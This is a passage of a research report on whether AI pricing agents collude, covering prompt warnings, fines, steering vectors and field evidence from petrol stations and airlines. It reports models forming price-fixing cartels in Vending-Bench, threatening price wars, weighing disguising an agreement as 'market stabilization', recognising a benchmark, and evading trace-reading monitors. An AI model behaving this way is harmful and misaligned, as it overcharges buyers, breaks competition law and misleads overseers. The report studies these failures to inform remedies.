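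Agents given a prompt that hints at collusion had a profit gain of 0.323 without the warning about thoughts and 0.621 with it. In that prompt, the researchers recommend cooperating with the competitor to raise prices and point out that a price war would help neither side. They tried nine combinations of prompts and warnings, so one odd result is not too surprising. Still, a firm that added this warning as a precaution could end up with more collusion.

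Garra used wording closer to what a regulator might require, telling agents that an antitrust regulator is monitoring the market and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties". The agents used DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and treatment. Prices come from the last 50 of 300 periods. Under P1, the prompt that warns against undermining profitability, adding the regulator text lowered the price index from 0.569 to 0.242, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price.

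Under P2, the prompt with the reminder about undercutting, the index rose slightly, from −0.166 to −0.044, and the number of runs above the Nash price rose from two to four. The warning may have moved both groups towards the competitive price from opposite sides, or this may be noise.

Garra's significance tests don't show whether the warning had an effect, because they compare P1 with P2 rather than agents with and without the warning. The gap between the two prompts was significant only without the warning, but with seven runs on each side, a real gap could easily fail to reach significance.

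The more successful warnings cut the overcharge by roughly a quarter to three-fifths, in models where a flat prohibition has either failed or not been tested.

### Asking for competition instead

Competitive instructions also had mixed results. When the Mila and IBM researchers told their agents to minimise the average market price, the price fell to 1.318, which is below the Nash price but well above cost. The agents kept a margin they had not been told to keep, and each seller earned 15.0 per period.

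A similar-sounding instruction, to maximise demand for the product, backfired. An agent that followed it would charge as little as possible and sell nearly 50 units. The agents given this instruction charged 1.839 and sold 35.9 units, fewer than the agents whose goal was profit. A sales manager might well write "maximise demand" believing it would keep prices low.

Shortening the agents' time horizon can also lower prices. A discount factor of zero brought Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents to the competitive price. With GPT-5-mini, it pushed the average price below the competitive level, to 1.046, almost exactly the same as under the compliance instruction. The model may be drawing on the textbook lesson that rivals with identical products compete the price down to cost. Applying that lesson here would lead it to undercharge, because the products in the test market are differentiated.

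Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek agent with a short-sighted one. Over ten runs the average price was 1.62, about halfway between the competitive price and the 1.80 that two patient agents charged. In the run they describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.653 and the short-sighted one 1.602, which would give the patient agent a profit of about 26.4 and the short-sighted one about 29.8. The short-sighted agent would have earned 32.7 if both had been patient, but a firm that compared its profit only with its competitor's would miss this loss.

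### A written constitution

The largest experiment, in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), used the market of Lin and colleagues. The two firms in this market do not set prices, but they can collude by taking one product each. The experiment tested GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of the six pairings.

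The compliance instruction here is a short constitution that prohibits coordinating output, restricting output to raise prices, and "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors". It also tells the agent that someone may monitor the firm's decisions, and that it should compete independently and maximise its own firm's profit.

The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how unevenly each firm split its output between the products and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the outcome under competition. A run counts as severe (grade 4) if, for example, a firm's output is more than 2.5 times as lopsided as under competition. Severe runs fell from 45 of 90 (50 per cent) without any rule to 40 of 90 (44.4 per cent) with the constitution, a difference that could easily be chance. The average grade fell only from 3.10 to 3.02.

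These averages combine very different results from different models. Grok-4 Fast improved under the constitution, from 3.20 to 2.40. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5 Mini got worse, from 2.93 to 3.60, even though a shorter instruction had lowered the same model's prices to cost in Keppo and colleagues' market.

### Taking the money away

Three of the teams also simulated a form of liability, by reducing the profits of agents whose conduct looked collusive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for when this should work. Let $\pi_C$ be a firm's profit per round from colluding and $\pi_N$ its profit from competing. If collusion triggers a sanction with probability $p$, and the sanction costs the firm $S$, then collusion stops paying when

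$$p\,S \;\ge\; \pi_C - \pi_N .$$

In this experiment, each firm gains about 360 per round by dividing the products. The lowest fine is 35 per cent of the round's profit, or 630 for a firm that earns 1,800 by colluding. That is enough to offset the gain if a colluding firm has at least a 57 per cent chance of paying it. Higher fines are 75 and 100 per cent of the profit, and persistent offenders can lose the right to produce for several rounds.

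A program with no language model in it checked for signs of market division. Over 90 runs it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs and the average grade to 1.82, and all six pairings improved.

This is the most striking result in any of the four experiments, but the fines may not fully explain it. Each round, the agents also read a notice with their current standing and advice on how to recover it, such as "diversify across commodities". Firms under the constitution got one general prohibition instead of this specific, repeated feedback. The experiment did not include a version with the notices but no fines, which would have separated the two effects.

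The program also detected collusion largely by lopsided output and dominance of a product, the same features that determine a run's grade. Agents that learned to avoid fines would therefore get better grades almost automatically, whether or not buyers paid less. The firms' combined profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, but the fines may account for some of that drop.

Garra's version has no such notices. Agents saw only their profit after a deduction and knew nothing of the rule behind it, which follows the economist Joseph Harrington's theory of cartels facing damages claims. In each period, seller $i$ observes

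$$\tilde\pi_i = \pi_i - \phi\, X_i ,$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of detection and $X_i$ is a running total of damages. Each period adds 15 per cent of the seller's current overcharge (the amount above the Nash price, times units sold) to the total, after a tenth of the old total has faded. The probability $\phi$ starts at 0.02. It climbs once the price index has averaged more than 0.2 over 25 periods, and it jumps when prices rise.

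If both sellers hold the monopoly price of 1.925, the overcharge is 0.452 on 36.5 units, or about 16.5 per period, and the running total levels off at about 24.7. With $\phi$ at 0.66, the deduction is 16.3, so each seller keeps about 17.4, less than it would earn by competing. If both charge 1.65 instead, the deduction is only about 2, and each keeps 26.9. The scheme therefore lowers the most profitable joint price from 1.925 to about 1.65 but leaves moderate collusion profitable.

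The agents' prices ended up lower than that, averaging 1.508 under P1. This is a price index of 0.080, compared with 0.569 without the scheme and 0.242 with the written warning. Three of the seven runs finished above the Nash price. The jump in $\phi$ after a price rise may help explain the low prices, since an agent that tries a higher price soon sees a disappointing profit and cannot know that a smaller rise would have been profitable.

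Fines did little in the experiment by the Mila and IBM researchers. A "warden", another copy of the same small DeepSeek model, set the fines. The researchers prompted it to keep prices low in the long run, but also to choose fines that would hardly affect the firms' profits. With two sellers, the average price fell from 1.669 to 1.641, a change well within the noise. With three sellers, it rose from 1.551 to 1.629.

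The warden's fines came to about 4 per cent of profit in the two-seller market. Collusion brought in four times as much, so the fines fell far short of the condition above. The average deduction under P1 in Garra's scheme was also small, at 4.7 per cent of profit over the last 50 periods, but that was because prices had already come down. The main difference is that Garra's deductions rise steeply with the overcharge. The warden had no fixed rule, so its fines gave a seller no clear reason to prefer one price over another.

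Garra also tested a remedy that needs neither instructions nor fines. A third seller joined the market and set its price at random between 1.43 and 1.52, a narrow range around the original Nash price. The two agents' average price under P1 fell to 1.325, below the new Nash price of 1.389. The added competition did more than any warning or penalty, but developers and deploying firms cannot be expected to bring in their own competitors.

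The table puts the price-setting results on the price index. The results from the quantity-setting market don't convert to this scale.

| Experiment | Model | Runs per version | Change | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 5 | Avoid collusion | 2.312 → 1.044 | 1.86 → −0.95 |
| | | | Avoid collusion, unequal data | 2.087 → 1.444 | 1.36 → −0.06 |
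| | | | Only the current period counts | 2.312 → 1.046 | 1.86 → −0.94 |
| Mila and IBM | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 | Avoid collusion | 1.669 → 1.900 | 0.43 → 0.94 |
| | | | Avoid collusion, with cartel definition | 1.669 → 2.068 | 0.43 → 1.32 |
| | | | Behaviour and thoughts monitored | 1.669 → 1.566 | 0.43 → 0.21 |
| | | | Minimise price | 1.669 → 1.318 | 0.43 → −0.34 |
| | | | Maximise demand | 1.669 → 1.839 | 0.43 → 0.81 |
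| | | | Fines from a warden | 1.669 → 1.641 | 0.43 → 0.37 |
| Mila and IBM | GPT-5.4 | 20 | Avoid collusion | 1.554 → 1.474 | 0.18 → 0.00 |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | Regulator warning, P1 | 1.730 → 1.582 | 0.57 → 0.24 |
| | | | Regulator warning, P2 | 1.398 → 1.453 | −0.17 → −0.04 |
| | | | Expected damages, P1 | 1.730 → 1.508 | 0.57 → 0.08 |

### Why the results disagree

Model ability explains part of the pattern. To follow an instruction not to collude, an agent has to work out what it would charge if it weren't colluding, and the prompt doesn't include that price. GPT-5.4 worked it out, but the small DeepSeek model did not. This is the cleanest comparison available because both models had the same market and wording. A firm that wrote its compliance instruction for a strong model and later switched to a cheaper one could therefore raise its prices while believing it had prevented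 collusion.

GPT-5-mini cut its prices to cost in one experiment and colluded more in another, so ability can't explain everything. The type of market probably matters here. An agent that sets a price can obey an instruction not to collude by charging less. In the quantity-setting market, even competing firms specialise to some extent, because their costs differ. An agent banned from specialising has to decide how much specialisation is legitimate, under a constitution that also requires it to maximise profit.

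The wording also differs, and no experiment varies it enough to isolate its effect. Some versions forbid collusion, some threaten penalties, and some only mention that someone is watching. None of the wordings quoted above simply tells the agent to obey competition law, though many firms would probably write that. Because the law mostly allows tacit collusion, an agent could follow that instruction and still charge 1.80.

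The teams also disagree because they define success differently. Judged by profit gain, the small DeepSeek model seemed to have partly stopped colluding, even though its buyers paid more. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a similar case from a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, in the standard test market under P1. In three of five markets, sellers settled on prices in the range the researchers class as collusive, roughly 1.70 to 2.31. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price. When the researchers replaced one seller's agent with a fresh copy, both sellers were in the collusive range in only 9 of the next 30 periods, compared with all 30 when the agents were left in place. But the fresh agents had opened near the highest price the prompt allowed, so prices left the collusive range by rising.

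Results also vary with the surrounding software, which made a large difference in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues. Each compliance experiment uses a single set-up, except for the unequal-data pairs, where the instruction had a very different effect. A developer could publish a tested instruction with its model, but the test results would apply only to set-ups like the one tested.

### When only one seller complies

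The researchers gave their compliance instructions to all the sellers in a market at once. A real firm would usually decide alone, and the test market gives a rough idea of how that would affect its profit. Suppose two sellers charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 each. If one adds a compliance instruction that works as well as it did in GPT-5.4, its price falls to 1.474. If the rival stays at 1.80, the compliant seller's profit rises to about 34, because it wins enough of the rival's customers to more than make up for the lower price.

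If the rival reacts as mildly as the GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues did under P1, it lowers its price to about 1.73, and the compliant seller earns about 32, close to what it earned before. The compliant seller's profit drops to 22.3 only if the rival matches its price cut in full. An accurate instruction might therefore cost a firm little while its competitor is slow to respond. An instruction with the effect it had on GPT-5-mini would immediately cut the firm's profit to about 4, even if the rival kept its price at 1.80.

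## Evidence on changing the model itself

A developer that changes its model affects every customer's agent at once, whatever prompts they use. Ordinary safety training can already target explicit collusion, because one seller has to propose an agreement and another has to accept it, and a model can learn to recognise both messages.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents describing how each company wants its models to behave. A general rule in such a document to obey the law would cover price-fixing agreements but, like the same rule in a prompt, would do little to prevent tacit collusion.

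### Models that can email their competitors

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a benchmark called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a vending machine business for one simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In an arena version, several models have machines at the same location and can email each other.

Claude Opus 4.6 used those emails to form a cartel. Its competitors were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model, Inc. reported. The price of bottled water rose to \$3, and according to Futurism, Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

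Other developers' models have done the same in a different market. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds and could use a chat channel. The prompts explained how to send messages but did not suggest coordinating prices. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of ten. The share of games with a score of at least seven ranged from 19 per cent for one version of Grok 3 to 75 per cent for Grok 4. These shares are only a rough guide, since they depend on o3's judgement alone and o3 also graded games it had played in.

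Later Claude models did not improve steadily. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier models. When it did collude, it enforced the agreement much more harshly than the agents in the tacit pricing experiments did, often threatening a price war against anyone who undercut the agreed price.

Claude Fable 5, which came next, started every cartel in the five arena runs in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

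The most encouraging result is in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. The comparison is imperfect because the other two models in Opus 5.5's games, from OpenAI and xAI, did not collude either, so it had fewer willing partners than a model that meets an eager cartel organiser. We also can't tell from the games what Anthropic changed between the two versions.

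Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a business alone, averaging \$9,235 against \$11,182. Its refusal to join cartels can't explain that gap, since there were no competitors to collude with.

A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Opus 4.8 once declined to raise prices with a competitor partly because doing so was "probably against the rules". *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, recognised Vending-Bench and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a price elasticity and a base level of sales. A developer can't rely only on a test its model has read about to learn how the model prices in a real shop.

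### What refusing an agreement leaves untouched

A game from July 2026 shows that an agreement may add little to the price. According to Reece (2026), three models were buying drinks at \$1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than \$2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to \$2.14. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight and then cut its price to \$2.14 too. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus.

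The agreement had collapsed by then, but both sellers were charging \$2.14, only a cent below the agreed minimum. A model trained to refuse every price proposal could also have reached \$2.14 by matching the price on the next machine. Whether \$2.14 is above the competitive price depends on demand, and the emails contain no information about demand.

A model that refuses to join a cartel may still set high prices, so the two behaviors need separate tests. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to join a cartel, but GPT-5.6 Terra set high prices in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, where the agents couldn't send messages. This comparison is only a loose illustration because the tests used different versions of OpenAI's models. To reduce tacit collusion, training has to change how the model chooses a price.

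### Steering the model towards lower prices

The Mila and IBM researchers tested one way of changing the model itself in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to shift its behaviour without changing the prompt. The small DeepSeek model in these experiments has 28 layers, and each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 3,584 numbers. The steering vector also has 3,584 numbers, which the software adds to the activations at one layer while the model writes.

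To build the vector, the researchers needed examples of the model reasoning towards collusion and towards competition, which they chose by what happened next in the market rather than by what the reasoning said. They started with ten ordinary runs in which both agents were instructed to maximise profit. For each of the 300 periods in a run, they reset the market to that point and simulated the next ten periods ten times. They used the average profit gain across these simulations to judge whether the market was heading towards collusion. The procedure covers about 300,000 simulated periods, with two pricing decisions in each.

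The researchers then selected 50 collusive and 50 competitive examples, leaving out the first two rounds of each run. According to the main text, the examples came from the periods with the largest rises and falls in expected profit gain, but according to the appendix, they came from the periods where it was highest and lowest. A sharp rise points to something the agent did in that period, while a high level may only mean that prices were already high.

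For each example, the researchers ran the prompt and the model's written reasoning back through the model and averaged the activations over the reasoning. If $\mathbf{h}^{\text{high}}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{low}}_i$ are these averages for the $i$-th collusive and competitive examples, the vector is the mean difference between them:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{high}}_i - \mathbf{h}^{\text{low}}_i\right).$$

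In a new run, the software scales $\mathbf{v}$ to length one and adds it with a strength $m$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every token the model writes:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + m\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

A positive $m$ pushes the model towards collusion, and a negative $m$ pushes it towards competition. The researchers tried several layers and got the best results at layer 18, about two-thirds of the way through the model. At layer 26, near the end, changing $m$ had no consistent effect on prices.

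The table gives the results at layer 18 when both sellers' agents received the vector.

| Strength $m$ | Average price | Price index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| −35 | 1.506 | 0.07 | 0.045 |
| −15 | 1.529 | 0.12 | 0.162 |
| 0 (no steering) | 1.669 | 0.43 | 0.442 |
| +15 | 1.675 | 0.45 | 0.400 |
| +35 | 1.738 | 0.59 | 0.625 |
| +50 | 1.766 | 0.65 | 0.781 |

At a strength of −50, the average price was two cents above the Nash price, and sellers kept almost none of the extra profit from collusion. No prompt came close to this with the same model.

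Choosing the examples by profit may have labelled some cases of overpricing as competitive, since this model often earns little because it charges too much. Pushing the model towards those examples could have raised prices, but the low price at −50 suggests that such cases did not dominate.

However, these runs also began with the invented round near the Nash price, so the vector only had to prevent the upward drift seen in unsteered agents. The researchers did not test whether it could bring down prices that were already high. Demand in these tests also had no random variation, unlike demand in a real shop.

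Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, have proved an unreliable sign of collusive pricing, so developers have to judge any such training by the prices it produces. Seven models that read the steered agents' traces failed to detect the shift between competitive and collusive pricing. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the most competitive agents an average collusion score of 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the most collusive ones 3.2. Lee and Park (2026) compared nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found a different problem. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's traces accurately reflected which competitors influenced its prices, but those prices were still above the Nash level.

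### Other prices, sellers and models

A developer would need the vector to work in markets unlike the one in which it was built. The Mila and IBM researchers tested this mainly by correlating price with steering strength, $m$, across seven values of $m$. A correlation near 1 means that prices reliably rise with $m$, but it doesn't show whether steered prices end up near the competitive level.

The first change was to the price scale. With both agents steered, the correlation was 0.95 in the original market, where a unit cost \$1, and 0.89 when a unit cost \$3.20. At \$10, the correlation fell to 0.46, a value that could easily arise by chance, though steering still had a clear effect on profit gain.

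The benchmarks for the \$10 market also look wrong. Multiplying every cost and price by ten should raise the Nash price from 1.473 to 14.73, but the paper lists 10.49. If the invented opening round used that figure, the agents began far below the competitive price, and the test provides little evidence about how well steering works in that market.

In a market with three sellers, the correlation was 0.92 when all three agents received the steering vector and 0.85 when two did. When only one did, it was 0.54 and not statistically significant. In the two-seller market, steering one agent still gave a correlation of 0.87. A developer that supplies one seller in a crowded market therefore probably has little influence on the overall price, even if its own model competes properly.

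The researchers also used the same examples to build vectors for five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. At a strength of −50, the versions with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters charged between 1.480 and 1.508. The 14-billion version charged 1.569, a price index of 0.21, although its profit gain was almost zero. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, charged 1.575 and priced erratically. The researchers describe the transfer to large models as almost flawless, but the 14-billion version's higher price seems inconsistent with that.

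The transfer was also between related models, because DeepSeek made its small model by training an older Qwen model on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. The results don't show whether the same examples would work in Claude, Gemini or GPT models, and only the companies that hold those models' weights can easily test this.

### Telling a high price from a collusive one

A developer doesn't know its customers' costs or demand, but it can simulate markets in which it knows both. It could let a model set prices in thousands of these markets, with different costs, products and numbers of sellers, and reward prices close to the Nash price in each.

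The Mila and IBM researchers name fine-tuning (further training on examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as options they did not try. They expect these methods to have longer-lasting effects than steering, but to need much more data and computing and be more likely to change unrelated abilities. A badly calibrated steering vector can also make a model less coherent and worse at its job, and these experiments measured only how well the steered models set prices.

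A trained model would still have to find the competitive price in a market it had never seen. In the test market, it could do so without knowing that price in advance. The most profitable price for seller $i$ in a single period, if the competitor's price stays the same, satisfies

$$p_i = c + \frac{\mu}{1-s_i},$$

which is the earlier formula for the Nash price with the seller's own share of buyers, $s_i$, in place of the common share $s$. An agent knows its own cost and sales, and it can estimate μ by changing its price slightly and watching how sales respond. Suppose both sellers start at the monopoly price of 1.925 and apply this rule in every period. Their prices fall to 1.66, then 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49, and approach the Nash price of 1.473.

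This rule also helps answer the objection that a model trained to charge low prices would fail sellers who have good reason to charge high ones, such as a lawful monopolist or a seller with scarce stock. If only one seller remains in the test market, the rule leads it to charge about 1.80, because buyers have no other seller to switch to. If a seller has only 20 units left and its competitor charges the Nash price of 1.473, its most profitable price is about 1.79, at which it sells exactly 20 units. At 1.473, it would run out and turn away more than half of its buyers.

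Patient DeepSeek agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments also settled at about 1.80, through tacit collusion. A developer that penalised a price of 1.80 would punish all three sellers, including the two with legitimate reasons. Training should therefore target how the agent arrives at the price. The steering vector came only from two-seller markets with unlimited stock. The researchers did not test it with a monopolist or a seller that was running out of stock, and it might push their prices too low.

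The one-period rule is too strict for some businesses. A shop may reasonably offer a low introductory price to win regular customers, or save stock for a busier week, and both require planning ahead. The model should ignore only the higher prices that competitors might charge later if it keeps its own price high now, which is a subtle distinction to teach. A developer would also have to check for undercharging, since GPT-5-mini priced almost at cost when Keppo and colleagues told it to consider only the current period.

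### Customers who prefer higher prices

Customers might leave a developer whose model makes them less money. Two sellers who each earn 32.7 at a price of 1.80 would each earn 22.3, about a third less, if both switched to a model that prices competitively. The Mila and IBM researchers expect competition between AI companies to make the problem worse, because firms want tools that raise profits and would favour the models that reach collusive prices fastest.

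But a seller can't get the higher profit back by switching alone. If it goes back to 1.80 while its competitor keeps a model that follows the one-period rule, the competitor charges about 1.61 and takes many of the seller's customers. The seller then earns about 22.5, while the competitor earns about 36. Even at its best steady price, about 1.63, the seller would earn only 23.7.

A seller therefore has little incentive to abandon a model that prices competitively as long as its competitors keep theirs. The incentive is stronger if several sellers in a market switch at about the same time, for instance because a popular pricing vendor changes the model behind its product. The sellers wouldn't need to discuss the change, and each might notice only that its profits had improved.

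A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can remove a steering vector, reverse its sign, or retrain the model to undo the developer's work. In the Mila and IBM experiments, changing the steering strength from −50 to +50 raised the average price from 1.494 to 1.766 and produced more profitable collusion than an explicit instruction to collude. The researchers recognise this danger and want any approved change to be hard for a deploying firm to undo unnoticed.

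Many sellers would never try to retrain their model to collude, and their agents would still price competitively by default. A firm that did would have to choose training examples and write code, which could give investigators evidence of intent that is normally missing in tacit collusion.

The same openness lets others apply a remedy that the developer has neglected. The researchers chose steering partly because a regulator or another outside party could build and check a steering vector from a small set of examples, without access to the developer's training process. A pricing-software vendor that runs an open model could do this too, and could test the result on its customers' sales data. A vendor that uses a closed model usually can't access the activations, so it would depend on the developer to make the change.

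## Evidence from real markets and live deployments

All of these experiments used simulated buyers. Keppo and colleagues noted in January 2026 that language-model pricing was too recent for large-scale public data to exist. The best field evidence comes from an older kind of pricing software, which spread among German petrol stations in 2017.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public office in real time. Researchers can therefore see what every station charges, but not which stations use pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations did from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

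Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, describe the method in a summary with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available.

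Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, since an ambitious manager might both buy software and raise margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software for all its stations, and its decision shouldn't depend on who manages any one station. Measured this way, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

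Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. Software that predicted demand better would also have helped stations without them, as would most other changes that a brand made in the same year. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. The 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* reported a similar rise of 38 per cent in two-station markets, or 3.2 cents per litre. That is about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

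Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but not more likely to follow a price rise. In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, which would fit algorithms that slowly learned not to undercut. This behaviour is closer to collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, with actual punishment, than the mild reactions of the GPT-4 agents. The evidence is still indirect because the researchers never saw the software's code, and they stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

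They also don't know which stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) reports that software from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. If neighbouring stations mostly bought the same product, changing that product might have been enough to bring margins down. If they bought different ones, separately built programs were setting high prices, and no single vendor could have fixed the problem. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

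### AI pricing and markups across the economy

*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses job advertisements to study AI pricing across the US economy, because firms don't usually disclose whether they use AI to set prices (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026, *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*). The share of advertised pricing jobs that asked for an AI skill, such as machine learning, rose from 0.12 per cent in 2010 to a peak of 1.61 per cent in 2021.

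The researchers matched the advertisements to the accounts of listed companies and compared 2010 with 2023. A firm's markup, the ratio of its sales to the cost of the goods it sold, grew by an extra 0.259 per cent for each extra percentage point of growth in the AI share of its pricing jobs. For a firm that took in \$1.50 for every dollar of cost, that would be an increase to just under \$1.504.

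The link is statistically significant only when the researchers control for the firms' 2010 characteristics, and it comes from medium-sized firms. For small and large firms, the estimates with these controls are slightly negative and could be due to chance. The link also needn't involve collusion. Adams and colleagues explain their findings with a model in which a monopolist, with no competitor to collude with, raises its markup as it learns more about its customers. Adopters also hired faster than other firms, which one would not expect if they were holding back output to keep prices up.

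Neither study isolates language models. Commercial language models came after the German software and after most of the period covered by Adams and colleagues. Their list of AI skills combines chatbots and natural language processing with much older statistical methods. Job advertisements also miss firms that buy their pricing from a vendor, as many small sellers would.

### Known uses of generative AI in pricing

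Three deployments come up repeatedly in this literature: Delta Air Lines, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, and Anthropic's Project Vend.

Delta sets some of its fares with help from Fetcherr, an AI pricing company. In July 2025, Delta's president said that these fares made up 3 per cent of its domestic network, according to Travel Weekly's *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy*. The airline planned to reach 20 per cent by the end of 2025, Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters in *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI*. Its use of AI in pricing may well grow further. In August 2026, its chief executive said that Delta used only "a small fraction" of the data around its business and gave pricing as one example, Leff (2026) reports in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*.

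Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Fetcherr's chief executive as speaking of "training our engine", which suggests that Fetcherr is both developer and vendor but doesn't establish that the engine is a language model. Delta says that the tool supports its analysts, according to PYMNTS's *Delta Says AI Speeds up Market Analysis to Price Airfares*. That could mean that an analyst approves every fare, or only that someone looks over a weekly summary. Neither statement shows whether Delta or Fetcherr sets the tool's objective. In a November 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), members of the House of Representatives complained that Delta had not answered the substantive questions three senators had asked.

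The senators were worried about personalised fares, not collusion. Delta denies that it sets fares from personal data, and passengers who dispute this filed a proposed class action on 1 December 2026 (TechSpot, *Delta Air Lines sued over claims it uses AI and personal data*, 2026). Fetcherr's other customers may matter more for collusion. Georgetown Law lists five other airlines: Azul, Royal Air Maroc, Virgin Atlantic, Viva Aerobus and WestJet. If two of them compete on a route, Fetcherr's system may help to set both airlines' fares.

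Xianyu's tool is a language model. Wang, You and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLP* how it finds comparable listings, reasons about differences in condition, and suggests a price, or discards the suggestion if its confidence is low. It serves millions of individual sellers a day, who can presumably ignore its suggestions. Xianyu's own team built the system with university researchers, so the marketplace, not the seller, determines the model's instructions.

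This setting is very different from the test market. The team trained the model to price accurately rather than to maximise profit, and someone selling one used phone has no future sales to protect from a price war. But prices could still stay too high for a different reason. The model bases its suggestions on other listings, and if sellers follow its suggestions, those listings increasingly reflect them. An error that made phones too expensive could then persist even if no seller reacts to competitors' prices.

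Keppo and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which Claude set prices in a small real shop. Anthropic supplied the model and ran the project, so the developer was also the deploying firm. The project involved one shop and no competing agent, so it can't show how two such agents would treat each other. Of the three deployments, Delta's most resembles the experiments, since a few airlines often compete on the same route and can watch each other's fares.

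### Sellers who differ from each other

In the main experiments, the competing agents were usually copies of each other. Real sellers have different models, data and goals, and Keppo and colleagues argue that such differences make collusion fragile. They started from two patient DeepSeek agents with 32 billion parameters, changed one feature at a time, and ran each version ten times.

The reported price increases use \$1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, as their benchmark. The Nash price falls as more sellers enter, so this benchmark is too high for markets with more than two sellers. The table adds the correct Nash price for each market, calculated from the same demand formula, and the resulting price index.

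| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise | Nash price for that many sellers | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two alike | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 1.47 | 0.32 |
| One sees rival prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% | 1.47 | 0.23 |
| One large model, one small | 1.78 | 21% | 1.47 | 0.67 |
| One language model, one fixed Q-learning agent | at least 1.51 | 2% | 1.47 | at least 0.07 |
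| One language model, one Q-learning agent still learning | at least 1.58 | 8% | 1.47 | at least 0.24 |
| Three alike | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Four alike | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| Five alike | at least 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | at least 0.26 |

The correction matters most for the claim that competition among five sellers nearly eliminates the overcharge, where the reported rise of 3 per cent becomes about 15 per cent. That figure is a minimum, because these runs never settled and the researchers recorded only the lowest price in the last period. With four sellers, the rise is about 23 per cent, much the same as with two. Three sellers charged \$2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of three, but the match may be a coincidence because \$2.00 is a round number. Prices did fall with enough sellers, but buyers in a market of five still paid noticeably more than the competitive price.

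Unequal data had a large effect. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at 1.55. At those prices, the better-informed agent earns about 27.7 per period and its rival about 24.8.

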